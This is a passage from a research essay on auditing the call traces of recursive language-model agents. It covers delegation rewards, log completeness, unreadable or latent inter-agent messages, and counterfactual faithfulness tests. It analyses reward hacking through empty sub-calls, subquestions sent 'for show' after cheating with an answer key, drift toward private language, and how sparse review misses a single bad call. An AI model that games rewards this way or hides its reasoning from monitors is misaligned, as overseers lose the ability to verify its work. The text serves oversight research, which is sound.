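Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong sub-answers on the longer file. The sub-answers were almost certainly wrong on the shorter file too, since neither file contains labels that a shell command could count. The task has three possible answers (more common, less common or equally common), so a guess has a fair chance of being right. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce a trace in which every sub-answer is wrong.

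### Rewarding each node

Gandhi and colleagues address part of this problem by giving each node credit for its own subtask. Their *node reward* is

*R* = *s* + λ × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*,

where *s* is the node's own success, from 0 to 1, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the successes of the *n* calls it launched directly. The number λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. For a node that launches no calls, the bonus is zero. Where the environment can verify a subtask exactly, *s* comes from that check. Otherwise it can come from a judge model or, failing that, from the result of the root task.

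Suppose λ is 0.4 and a node solves its task:

- With no sub-calls, it earns 1.
- With four sub-calls, of which three succeed, it earns 1 + 0.4 × ¾ = 1.3.
- With one trivial sub-call that succeeds, it earns 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4.

This example is an inference from the formula, not a behaviour that Gandhi and colleagues observed. A node can earn more from one pointless sub-call than from sensibly dividing a hard problem when one part goes wrong. If all four parts succeed, the useful division earns 1.4, the same as the pointless sub-call, so the bonus does not distinguish the two. To compute updates, the method subtracts the average root reward of other attempts at the same task from each of these rewards. That average does not depend on what this node did, so subtracting it leaves the differences between the rewards unchanged.

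The researchers chose an average over the children partly to avoid a worse incentive. When they tested a bonus that depended on the number of successful children instead, the model learned to launch many sub-calls on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40 of 50. With the average, training stayed stable. This is evidence against runaway delegation with the average, but the run was short, and the measurements they plotted (success, number of sub-calls and time per step) would not show whether the subtasks had become easier.

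The main experiments used the bonus only on OOLONG-Real, where λ was 0.4 to help the model start delegating. λ was zero on TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which players make items from other items, and on DeepDive, a set of web-research questions. With λ at zero, all three cases above receive a reward of 1.

Even without the bonus, rewarding nodes separately can improve performance, which gives developers a reason besides auditing to score subtasks. On TextCraft-Synth, a model trained with separate rewards for its nodes succeeded on 89% of test tasks, compared with 79% when every node received the root's reward.

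Gandhi and colleagues found that the resulting trees often suited their tasks. In the crafting game, items that needed more intermediate steps led to deeper trees, and 83.9% of sub-calls ran at the same time as others. On DeepDive, where each search tends to depend on the one before, 1.6% did. Nearly all successful runs on OOLONG-Real had a single layer of sub-calls, which suits reading a long document in pieces. This result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because a model would produce a single layer by following the prompt, which recommended pieces of about 32,000 characters and said not to delegate anything shorter.

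On two of the tasks, the reward for a sub-call also depends on how it did the work. The judge, GPT-5-mini, has instructions to fail a node on OOLONG-Real if it used text matching instead of reading. On DeepDive, it must fail a node that forwards nearly its whole goal to a child, even if the answer is correct. Such step-level judging could remove some of the incentive for empty sub-calls. However, OOLONG-Real gave a bonus for delegation without instructing the judge to check whether the delegation was useful. The DeepDive judge had to make that check, but DeepDive had no delegation bonus.

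*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* describes success-based node rewards as "silent about decomposition", since solving a subtask does not show that it was the right subtask to create. Its method adds a separate reward for each delegation. If the whole task succeeds, a delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves beneath it, where a leaf is a node that launches no calls. In a solved tree with four leaves, a delegation that leads to three of them earns 0.75.

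This rewards a sub-call for organising a large share of the work, and the researchers report that it helps most when subtasks depend on one another. But the formula has an awkward extreme case. If the root passes the entire task to one child, and the child solves it alone, the tree has a single leaf and the delegation earns the maximum of 1. Each part of an even four-way split earns only 0.25. So this reward, too, can be highest when the call tree contains the least information about how the model solved the problem. (This is again an inference from the formula, not a reported result.)

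### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

The Kimi Team trains only the root model and keeps its helpers frozen, partly because it is hard to tell how much each model contributed to a result. The final answer can be correct even when a helper made mistakes, or wrong even when most helpers did well. Training the root and helpers together could also be unstable. The team treats the helpers' replies as part of the environment, so training continues to favor subquestions that an older model can understand. The helpers are copies from earlier points in training, small ones at first and larger ones later.

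The reward in *Kimi K2.5* has three terms:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The performance term measures the result of the whole task. The team added the parallel term because of what it calls *serial collapse*, in which the root model learns to do everything itself. A model that already manages reasonably well alone may rarely delegate, and its early attempts may go badly, so a reward for results does little to reinforce delegation. The call tree then stays a single node even when the task would be easy to divide.

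A reward for launching helpers creates the opposite risk. In *spurious parallelism*, the root model launches many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task, because their number alone raises its reward. An auditor would see a wide tree that reflects the parallel term and shows very little about the problem. The finish term is meant to prevent this by rewarding completed subtasks. But it seems to share a weakness with the bonus of Gandhi and colleagues, since trivial subtasks are the easiest to complete.

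The Kimi Team reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only performance is rewarded and launching an empty helper earns nothing extra. Whether the model stops launching them depends on whether doing so lowers its reward.

One possible drawback is time, which the team measures in *critical steps*. For each stage of a run, it adds the root's steps to those of the slowest helper. If the root takes one step to launch three helpers that work for ten steps each, the stage counts as 11 steps, while one agent doing the same work in sequence would need about 30. This measure favours dividing long jobs evenly. Adding five helpers that stop after two steps would leave the count at 11. As the team points out, these extra helpers bring no benefit under this measure, but they aren't penalised either.

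The choice of training tasks does more to make delegation useful. The team wrote prompts that require searching many sources or downloading many files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, but both accuracy and parallelism rose during training. On broad searches, the finished system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. Gains of that size are hard to explain if most of the helpers were idle, though they don't show that any particular helper contributed.

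### What none of the rewards depends on

A pure outcome reward, such as the one Zhang and colleagues use, does not depend on whether the root model uses the replies to its sub-calls. With the delegation bonus of Gandhi and colleagues, a sub-call can raise the total reward even if the root model ignores the reply. The extra reward terms in Kimi K2.5 can have the same effect until they reach zero.

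None of these rewards directly measures whether the final answer used the sub-answers. Gandhi and colleagues reward correct sub-answers, the Kimi Team temporarily rewards finished ones, and a judge may fail a node whose delegation is plainly useless, as on DeepDive. But a sensible subquestion can get a correct reply that has no effect on the final answer. The rewards also don't measure whether a person could understand the subquestions, or whether a root model's written plan matches what its code does.

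A task can make the root model depend on its sub-calls even when the reward does not require it to. When Gandhi and colleagues trained on OOLONG-Real, the model's context window held 32,000 tokens and every document had at least 55,000. The root model could not read a whole document, so it had to use sub-answers, search the text with code or work from only part of it. For part of training, it tried to print everything, which filled its window, before it went back to delegating the document in pieces. In that setting, having sub-calls read the pieces was the most reliable way to get a good score.

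In the final evaluation, the model had a context window of 256,000 tokens, enough to hold the test documents. It kept delegating, as it was still prompted to do. The root could now have read a document itself, so a trace full of sub-calls was no longer a sign that it needed them.

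## What the trace leaves out and how readable it is

An auditor needs a complete, readable call trace to judge whether the sub-calls produced an answer. Whether the trace is complete depends mostly on the software that saves the run. Its readability depends on how much text the run produces and what language the models write in, and training can change both.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

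The most basic gap in the trace is the model's reasoning within each call. In their original experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, so it reasoned before each message, but OpenAI does not give users the full text of that reasoning. In the query 74 run, GPT-5 put its guesses at the dish and the town into its first search, before any sub-call. The trace contains those guesses but not how GPT-5 arrived at them, which was arguably the hardest step of the problem.

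This is less of a problem for the trained models in the November 2026 paper, because Zhang and colleagues disabled the models' separate thinking step. Any reasoning the root model wrote down went into messages that the harness could save. But a model also does a lot of computation before it writes its first word, and no saved text records that.

Prompts can also remove reasoning from the trace. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 prompted as a recursive program solved 50.6% of the problems, and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split them. The hints include a template for subquestions that ends by asking for the final value alone, without prose or a derivation. The trace of such a run is therefore largely a set of bare values. The hints changed several things at once, so the gain may have nothing to do with the missing derivations.

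When a run makes no sub-calls, the auditor has only the root model's messages and code. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, about 64% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's runs made no sub-calls. On LongReason, where its sub-calls fell to almost none, the root model wrote about 3,000 tokens over eight turns. Such a trace is a single model's chain of thought with some code in it, and its steps are not isolated from one another because the root model keeps its whole history.

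### Judgements inside the code

An auditor can also use the code to answer questions that would otherwise need reading. The search function in the query 74 run returned at most five passages for each of nine terms, so GPT-5 could have seen at most 45 passages of about 800 characters from a collection of 8.3 million tokens. The function went through the documents in order and stopped at the fifth match, so the passages for a common word like "festival" could have been irrelevant or all have come from one document. The article that contained the answer was seventh in the list. An auditor can see the search rule in a few lines of code, but has to rerun the search to find out what it skipped.

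Keyword rules are a more serious case. When Zhang and colleagues switched off sub-calls for Qwen3-Coder, the model had to use keyword heuristics on tasks that require understanding each line. For example, a rule that labels questions beginning with "who" as "human being" would miss one in the same data that begins "Name the child left on a doorstep", and the resulting count would look as exact as one based on reading the questions.

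Another prompted run by Qwen3-Coder was told to compare two labels across 3,182 questions without estimating. The code block the researchers show sends questions to sub-calls in batches, but a limit in the loop stops it after about 1,000 questions. In a code comment, the model describes this as more accurate than an earlier, smaller count. The final answer was correct. An auditor who read only the subquestions would see hundreds of sensible requests for labels and could easily miss that the block covered less than a third of the data.

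Error handling can drop evidence as well. In one of the trained OOLONG runs, the code skipped any sub-answer it couldn't parse and printed a short error message. Each sub-answer covered 20 questions, so one badly formatted reply would have removed 20 labels from the count. A quick way to check for this is to compare the sum of the label totals with the number of questions. In the longer run, both are 6,374, so no question went missing.

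### What a log has to save

The harness shortens printed output before the root model reads it, so the log needs to include both the full output and the shortened version. Suppose a block of code prints 60,000 characters and the harness returns the first 20,000. An auditor with only the full output may think the root model received a fact that appears at character 45,000, while an auditor with only the shortened version can't tell what the harness cut.

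To rebuild a run, the log would have to include:

- the exact input and output of every call, with the model version and settings, and any reasoning text the provider returns;
- every block of code, in the order it ran, with errors and both versions of its printed output;
- the original prompt, and enough of the variables to recompute the rest;
- for each sub-call, the code that launched it and the variable that received the reply;
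- anything the harness changed, such as a summary that replaced older messages;
- anything the code read from outside the run, such as a file or a web page.

History summaries and persistent sessions are easy to overlook. According to the documentation for *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the software can automatically summarise the root model's history, and the root model then acts on the summary. It can also keep a session open so that a later request can use the context and history of earlier ones. A log of only the later request would then omit some of what shaped the answer.

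A log should include the sub-answers because models sample their words at random, so running the program again may produce different ones. An auditor can test the log by rerunning the saved code with the saved sub-answers inserted in place of the model calls. If this replay ends in a different answer, something outside the log affected the original run, perhaps a random number or a file that has since changed. If the answers match, the log is complete enough to reproduce what the code did, though it may still lack the root model's reasons for writing that code.

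Even careful researchers can end up with an incomplete set of traces. In the no-recursion setting of their experiment with chains of four tasks, Zhang and colleagues started one root run for each of 2,000 chains but had saved trajectories for only 84% of the runs. They explain that failed calls can lack one. An auditor working from those files would miss about one run in six, and the missing runs are probably the ones most worth examining.

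The same project also deliberately deleted an instruction from its saved prompts. While collecting examples to teach recursion, the researchers had added a note to 59% of the teacher model's calls, asking it to write its solution as a single program. Deleting such a note is normal when a student model is meant to learn the behaviour without it. But someone who read the saved examples as a record of the teacher's behaviour would not know that the researchers had asked for single programs.

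### Following sub-answers through the code

With a full log, an auditor can work out which sub-answers could have reached the final answer. Programmers use the same method, called data-flow analysis, to find where a value in a program came from:

1. Find the line that set the final answer.
2. List the variables that line used, and those in any condition that decided whether it ran.
3. Find the lines that set those variables, and repeat step 2 for each.
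4. Stop at a sub-answer, at the original prompt, or at text the root model typed itself.

In the trained model's OOLONG run on 6,374 questions, the last block of code compared two totals, 1,442 for "human being" and 568 for "entity". The totals came from a list of labels taken from 319 sub-answers. The run made 321 sub-calls, but two were small tests of the labelling prompt, and their replies did not enter the count.

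The conditions in step 2 compared the totals to choose one of three ready-made sentences in the code, one for each possible result. A tool that followed only copied text would miss these conditions and report that no sub-answer reached the final answer.

The method shows only that a sub-answer *could* have mattered. Each of the 319 sub-answers covered at most 20 questions, and the two totals differed by 874, so none of them alone could have changed the result.

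Tracing an answer back through the code can also miss real influence, as it does in the shorter training run that Zhang and colleagues print beside this one. The root model used nearly the same program on 787 questions. The code counted 108 locations and 143 human beings and printed the totals. On the next turn, the root model typed a sentence saying that location was less common than human being and submitted it. Tracing that answer back through the code leads only to the typed text. The 40 sub-answers behind the count almost certainly influenced the answer, but they did so through the root model's reading of the printed totals. An auditor can confirm that the sentence agrees with the totals, but this is weaker evidence than a path through the code, because a root model that had guessed correctly would have typed the same sentence.

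The two small tests in the longer run probably influenced the answer in this way too. The root model went ahead after reading their results, so those results may have affected the answer without entering any variable used to produce it.

Retyping can also introduce errors. In the failed OOLONG-Pairs run, where Qwen3-Coder wrote its own answer instead of returning its stored list, the code had found 131 matching users, which makes 8,515 pairs. The block that formatted the list printed only the first 50, so the model couldn't be relied on to copy the full list.

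A harness could require the final answer to come from a variable, which would help with long lists like this one. But a root model could still type an answer into a variable one line earlier, so the auditor would have to check that the variable held a computed value. In the recursion training examples, Zhang and colleagues rewrote each submission so that the code stored the answer in a variable first. In the example they print, the variable holds a total that the code added up from 33 records. They rewrote the submissions to teach the model to pass tasks on, but the change also makes the answer easier to trace.

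### How much a reviewer can read

A trace can be complete and still be too long for anyone to read. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B made an average of 417 sub-calls per run. Suppose a reviewer picks 40 of them at random. If exactly one of the 417 is bad, the chance of picking it is 40/417, or about 10%. If 5% are bad, the chance of picking at least one is about

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

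Random checks can therefore catch behavior that recurs across many sub-calls, but they are likely to miss a single bad one. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would need to read 396 of the 417 sub-calls. For misconduct, the rare case is the one that matters, because opening the answer key once is enough to spoil a run.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad sub-call they read. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chances fall to about 5% and 64%.

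The sub-calls in an average run by this model contain about 670,000 tokens of input and output. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 33 hours to read all of it, and a little over three hours to read the sample of 40.

The number of sub-calls also varies widely between runs. Only 35.8% of runs made any, and those that did averaged about 1,160 each. On OBLIQ-Bench, the average was 2,240. In a run of that size, a random sample of 40 sub-calls would include a single bad one less than 2% of the time.

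Reviewers can do better than picking sub-calls at random because code writes most subquestions from templates. In the long OOLONG run, all 321 subquestions share one set of instructions, so a reviewer can read the instructions once and then check labels against questions. When a run starts over several times, data-flow analysis can shorten the review further by setting aside sub-answers from abandoned attempts. Ignoring those sub-answers completely would be risky, though, because a sub-call can break a rule without contributing to the answer.

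Short sub-answers are quick to read but slow to check. In the orchestration prompt for their models, Zhang and colleagues ask for terse, structured replies that code can process. A reply such as the label "entity" is easy to read but gives no reason, so the reviewer has to go back to the question and decide again to find out whether the label is right.

### Whether the language stays readable

So far the subquestions have been in ordinary English. A reward for correct answers doesn't require that, and evidence from single models suggests that reasoning can drift away from it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's chain of thought was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which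 slightly reduced performance.

The language of later reasoning models drifted more subtly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that uses ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in unusual and sometimes baffling ways. This is harder to detect automatically than a switch to Chinese, since every word is in the dictionary.

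Unlike a chain of thought, a subquestion has to be interpreted by another call. The argument for frozen helpers, like those the Kimi Team used, is based on this difference. If the root model starts to abbreviate its subquestions in a private way, a frozen helper, which has never learned the abbreviation, misinterprets the request and returns a worse answer. This makes the final answer worse and lowers the reward, so training discourages the abbreviation. If the helper is also being trained, it can learn the abbreviation along with the root model. The abbreviation then doesn't lower the reward, and training may even favour it if it saves space or avoids mistakes.

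An older experiment supports this. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small chatbots to negotiate with each other. During reinforcement learning, they updated only one of the two bots because updating both had led the bots away from human language.

But a frozen helper only keeps calls readable to models, and people may not be able to read everything a model can. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts that improved a frozen language model's performance on tasks such as classification. Many of the best prompts were ungrammatical gibberish, and some also worked on other models. So a root model could in principle learn strange wording that gets good answers from a frozen helper. A root model that starts with fluent English and has to describe a new subtask each time has less room for this than a search for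 one short, reusable prompt, but the experiment shows that a frozen helper doesn't guarantee calls that people can read.

The argument also applies only to text that a helper reads, and only when the helper's reply affects the reward. It doesn't apply to subquestions whose answers go unused, or to the notes and variable names that the root model writes for itself.

The recursive programs that Zhang and colleagues trained are an intermediate case. Their updates use only the root model's text, so no update directly teaches a sub-call to read a new shorthand. But the root model and its sub-calls share weights, so every update to the root also changes the sub-calls that read its text. Agents trained with the method Gandhi and colleagues propose have more room for private usage, because the updates cover both the nodes that write subquestions and the nodes that answer them.

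In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the root model still writes plain English after 100 or more training steps, including what it will inspect, what it found, and clear instructions with sample questions for its sub-calls. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate other points, the training was fairly short, and the system prompt included an instruction to plan in prose. Their training software had a gibberish filter, but they used it only for monitoring, so it did not remove unreadable runs from training. A longer run with a weaker instruction to plan in prose would be a harder test.

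### Messages without words

Some developers of multi-agent systems have stopped passing text between agents. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RecursiveMAS. Despite its name, it is a loop of agents, for example a planner, a critic and a solver, that refine a solution over several rounds, rather than a recursive language-model program.

A language model normally uses its *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, to choose the next word. Each agent in RecursiveMAS instead feeds its hidden states back into itself for a number of steps, then sends them to the next agent through a small trained network that converts them to a form the receiver can use. Only the last agent writes text, and it does so only after the last round, when it gives the answer.

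Zou and colleagues report that this method raised accuracy by an average of 8.3% over the systems they compared it with, ran 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, and used 35% to 76% fewer tokens. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the text, because the model has to score its entire vocabulary to choose each word.

Training is another reason to use hidden states instead of text. The researchers adjust the connections between agents by working backwards from errors in the final answer through every round. They show that, under certain assumptions, this learning signal remains strong through hidden states but nearly vanishes through words the model is confident about. This stage of training therefore optimizes the connections for the final answer and does not reward messages that a person could interpret.

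Other groups report similar savings. Interlat, from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), inserts one agent's hidden states into another's input between two special markers, and *LatCom* (2026) is about compressing such messages. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026) have agents pass along the internal memory that a model builds up as it reads. Their system wrote 53% to 80% fewer tokens than agents that exchange text and ran up to 2.78 times as fast.

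A developer could log every number these agents exchange. The record would be complete, and a replay could reproduce the answer, but nobody could read it. An auditor would need interpretability tools to translate the hidden states into words, and would then have to trust the translation.

Recursive language-model programs have some protection against sub-calls returning hidden states instead of text, because their code needs text to count labels or search for names. The protection is weaker where one reply only feeds another model. In the query 74 run, the code pasted one sub-call's reply straight into the next subquestion. A developer who wanted more speed could send that reply as hidden states, and the trace would lose the line that gives the year, the pageant and the winner's full name.

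## What it means for a subquestion to be faithful, and how to test it

Even with a complete and readable trace, an auditor still has to find out whether the program reached its answer in the way the trace suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can look at that process directly, so researchers test for conditions that a faithful explanation should meet. For a call tree, there are three:

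- *Dependence.* The final answer depends on the sub-answer. With a different sub-answer, the program would at least sometimes have given a different final answer.
- *Stated purpose.* The subquestion states what the caller is really trying to find out.
- *Sufficiency.* The recorded steps are enough to reach the answer. A competent reader who followed them would end up in the same place.

Suppose a root model calls a helper to summarise a contract when it needs only to find out whether anyone has signed it. The final answer depends on the reply, but the subquestion hides what the reply is for. If the subquestion is instead whether anyone has signed the contract, but the root model also relies on recalled information about the company, the purpose is clear but the recorded steps don't fully account for the answer.

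### Properties that are easy to confuse with faithfulness

A faithful trace can contain mistakes. The coding agent Pi received two counts from its sub-agent that were almost certainly wrong, but its trace was faithful if it based its answer on them. If a root model instead answers from memory without using its sub-answers, its trace is unfaithful even if everything in it is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg use *plausibility* to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe systems in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human explanations, writes a reason for it. The reason can be persuasive but unrelated to the decision. Similarly, if the root model in a call tree sent out ten sensible subquestions after settling on its answer, they would be plausible but would not have affected the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation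 may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

Completeness concerns what the log contains. A log can include every call and still contain fifty whose replies the root model threw away.

Monitorability depends on what the monitor is looking for. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. For example, if a root model's code opens the answer key and the model then sends out subquestions for show, those subquestions are unfaithful, but a monitor can still catch the misconduct from the line that opens the file.

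### The OOLONG-Pairs run

The failed Qwen3-Coder run on OOLONG-Pairs meets only some of these conditions. The task was to list every pair of users who each had at least one question of the type "description and abstract concept" or "abbreviation". The prompted model built a list of pairs from its sub-answers, but then wrote out a different, wrong answer.

Qwen3-Coder tried to return the stored list but failed. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because they had neither tuned the prompt for this model nor trained the model for the role. The model kept reclassifying the questions with new sub-calls until a prompt told it to give a final answer.

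The stated purpose of the subquestions was to get the type of each question, which the root model needed. But the recorded steps were not sufficient to produce the answer the user received, which the root model wrote out itself. Following the first round of steps gives the stored list of 8,515 pairs instead. The written answer may still have depended on the sub-answers, because the root model's input had included the number of matching users and the first 50 pairs. An auditor would have to change the sub-answers and rerun the program to find out.

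If the program had returned the stored list, the same subquestions and sub-answers would have been a faithful record of its answer. A trace is therefore faithful only relative to a particular answer, so an auditor can't establish faithfulness from the sub-calls alone.

### The first tests

The method of changing written reasoning and watching the answer goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked with a single model's chain of thought on multiple-choice questions, and they changed it in four ways:

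- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the reasoning.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether extra computation alone improved the answer.

In one example, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and picked 4.67%. The planted mistake affected the choice, since the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly nearer to 6%.

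Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to prove that reasoning was faithful. They had no independent access to the model's real reasoning, and they could not be sure they had thought of every way it might differ from the written reasoning. The same limits apply to call traces.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied the cutting and mistake tests to lists of subquestions and sub-answers. In one version, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, as a sub-call does. But the model read the whole list before giving its final answer, and no code processed the sub-answers. In a recursive program, code may process a sub-answer that the root model never reads, so a test must also rerun the code.

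### Five tests for a call tree

Most of these tests begin by restoring the run to a chosen point. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tests whether models can repair the failed runs of office-work agents, re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly. A recursive program that only reads a fixed document is easy to restore, because its state consists of the root model's history and the REPL's variables. Programs that send emails or change files are much harder to restore. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, does not cover real tools with side effects.

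**Replace a sub-answer.** The procedure is:

1. Restore the run to the moment when the sub-call returned.
2. Insert a different sub-answer in the same format.
3. Run the rest of the code, and let the root model continue until it returns an answer.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the final answer differs from the recorded one.

The auditor can also rerun only the root model's later code, unchanged, to see whether the sub-answer affects the result through that code. Letting the root model continue also captures any effect from the model reading the sub-answer.

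A test is more informative when the replacement implies one particular new answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, use fact-checking questions where a fixed rule turns the answers to yes-or-no subquestions into a verdict. They flip sub-answers and check whether the model gives the verdict the rule now implies. This is stricter than counting any change, since a model might respond to a strange edit with an arbitrary answer. It is also better evidence than agreement between the original sub-answers and the original verdict, because the model could have reached that verdict directly from the input.

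The replacement should also be something the program might really have received. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences inserted into a single model's chain of thought had little effect when the model would not have written them itself, and larger effects when the researchers sampled them from the model at that point. To replace a sub-answer, an auditor can run the helper repeatedly and keep a reply with a different meaning. If the helper always gives the same reply, the auditor could change the relevant fact in the helper's copy of the document, so that the helper writes the false sub-answer itself.

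Replacement can also test the stated purpose. In the contract example, the auditor would change the main points of the summary and leave the remark about the signature alone, then do the reverse. If only changing the remark affects the final answer, the request for a summary did not describe the information the caller used.

An auditor can test whether a sub-answer matters by **deleting it** and rerunning the program from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar in a search agent, removing one of the ten documents shown at a search step and replaying the rest of the run. In a recursive program, an empty sub-answer may crash the code, which reveals little about whether its content mattered, so the auditor should decide in advance how to count such runs. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which also edits intermediate values,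 counts missing or unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit. This gave a larger estimate of the gap it was measuring than treating them as missing data did.

An auditor can test a subquestion by having a model that has not seen the task paraphrase it, then sending the paraphrase to the same helper. If the program now does worse, the original wording may have conveyed something beyond its plain meaning, for example through a private abbreviation. The auditor should check the paraphrase before sending it, because a careless one can drop a condition that the helper needed.

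The auditor can also cut the trace short, stopping the run before the first sub-call and again after each one, and asking the root model for its answer each time. If the model gives the recorded answer before the first sub-call, it probably didn't need any of them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) explains a weakness of this test. If the model needs a calculation that it always does near the end, every earlier cut produces a poor answer, so the test doesn't detect the contribution of the earlier sentence that set out the plan. The test also works only for short answers, since a root model can't reliably write out 8,515 pairs that its code hasn't yet computed.

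The auditor can **rerun a node with another model** by giving that model the recorded input of the call. To test whether the whole trace is sufficient, the auditor can give the second model only the user's question, the subquestions and the sub-answers, and ask for the final answer. The second model might know the answer from memory, so the auditor should also ask it without the sub-answers.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost with 20 repeats |
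| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a sub-answer | The final answer depends on its content | If nothing changes, the fact may have a second source, or the root model may have caught the error | 20 altered and 20 plain reruns |
| Delete a sub-answer | The program needs it | A change may only mean that the code crashed | 20 altered reruns, with the same plain reruns for comparison |
| Paraphrase a subquestion | The result depends on the exact wording | Whether the question states the caller's purpose | 20 helper calls and 20 altered reruns, with the same plain reruns |
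| Cut the trace short | The root model could already give its answer | Which earlier step led to that answer | 20 short replies at each cut |
| Rerun a node with another model | The recorded input is enough to produce the output | Whether the original model used that input | 20 calls with the sub-answers and 20 without |

### Measuring the effect of a sub-answer

A rerun can give a different final answer even when the auditor has altered nothing. According to Shah, this happens with hosted models even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The effect of a sub-answer is therefore a difference between two rates:

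*E* = *r*(replaced) − *r*(plain).

Here *r*(replaced) is the share of runs whose final answer differs from the recorded one after the auditor replaces the sub-answer, and *r*(plain) is the same share when the auditor restores the run to the same point and lets it continue with the original sub-answer.

Canale and Soulis use the same kind of comparison. They replace one of an agent's actions, measure how often the agent then succeeds, and subtract its success rate when they replay the original action. Without the subtraction, a model that proposed a useless replacement would get credit whenever the agent happened to do better on its second try.

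Both sets of runs have to start at the same step. Shah explains that rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later decision. An early step that doesn't affect the outcome can then seem important because a decisive later step came out differently. If the plain reruns start at the same step, they include the same later randomness, which cancels out on average when the two sets are compared.

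A few reruns give only a rough estimate of *E*. When both rates are near one half, chance typically moves the estimate by about 32 percentage points (its standard error) with 5 runs on each side, 16 points with 20, and 7 points with 100. Canale and Soulis use five runs on each side but average over 62 failures. Bogdan and colleagues, who wanted to judge individual sentences, used 100 reruns for each.

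The OOLONG-Pairs run cost $1.12. At that price, testing one of its sub-answers with 20 reruns that replace it and 20 that don't would cost about $45, although reruns that start partway through should be cheaper. After training on short tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 417 sub-calls per run. Even if one block of code launched them all, so that they could share the 20 reruns with nothing replaced, testing each one would take 417 × 20 + 20 = 8,360 reruns. An auditor would have to test a sample of the sub-answers or replace them in groups.

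### An invented example

In this invented example, a user supplies a folder of documents about a lease and asks for the latest month in which the tenant can give notice. One block of code launches three sub-calls. Their replies are that the lease ends in December 2027, the notice period is three months, and no amendment changes that period. Given these replies, the root model outputs "September 2027".

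The auditor restores the run to the point where the replies arrive. In 20 plain reruns, the answer changes twice, so *r*(plain) is 10%. The auditor then replaces each reply in turn, doing 20 reruns for each.

| Sub-answer | Replacement | Runs with a changed answer | *E* | Answer that should follow | Runs that gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lease ends in December | October | 19 | 85 points | July 2027 | 18 |
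| Notice period is three months | Six months | 3 | 5 points | June 2027 | 1 |
| No amendment | Amended to four months | 12 | 50 points | August 2027 | 4 |

The answer clearly depends on when the lease ends, and the root model nearly always draws the right conclusion from the new date. For the notice period, the effect is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points, so the root model may not be using that reply. It may have already printed the lease and read the clause itself. If so, an auditor who looked only at the subquestions would misidentify where the three months came from.

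The reply about amendments affects the answer, but only 4 of the 12 changed answers match the expected one. Suppose that in the other eight, the root model wrote that the documents conflicted and that it could not determine the answer. The reply would then serve more as a warning than as a number to use in the calculation. The count of changed answers alone would not show this. Testing the three sub-calls took 80 reruns in total.

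### Hard cases

The measure gives too low a value when two sub-calls establish the same fact. In their LongCoT-mini experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints in which they suggested sending a subproblem out a second time with rephrased instructions and accepting the answer only if both replies agreed. If an auditor replaces one reply, the disagreement may lead the root model to repeat the sub-call and recover the original answer. Replacing either reply alone then has an effect near zero, although replacing both would change the result.

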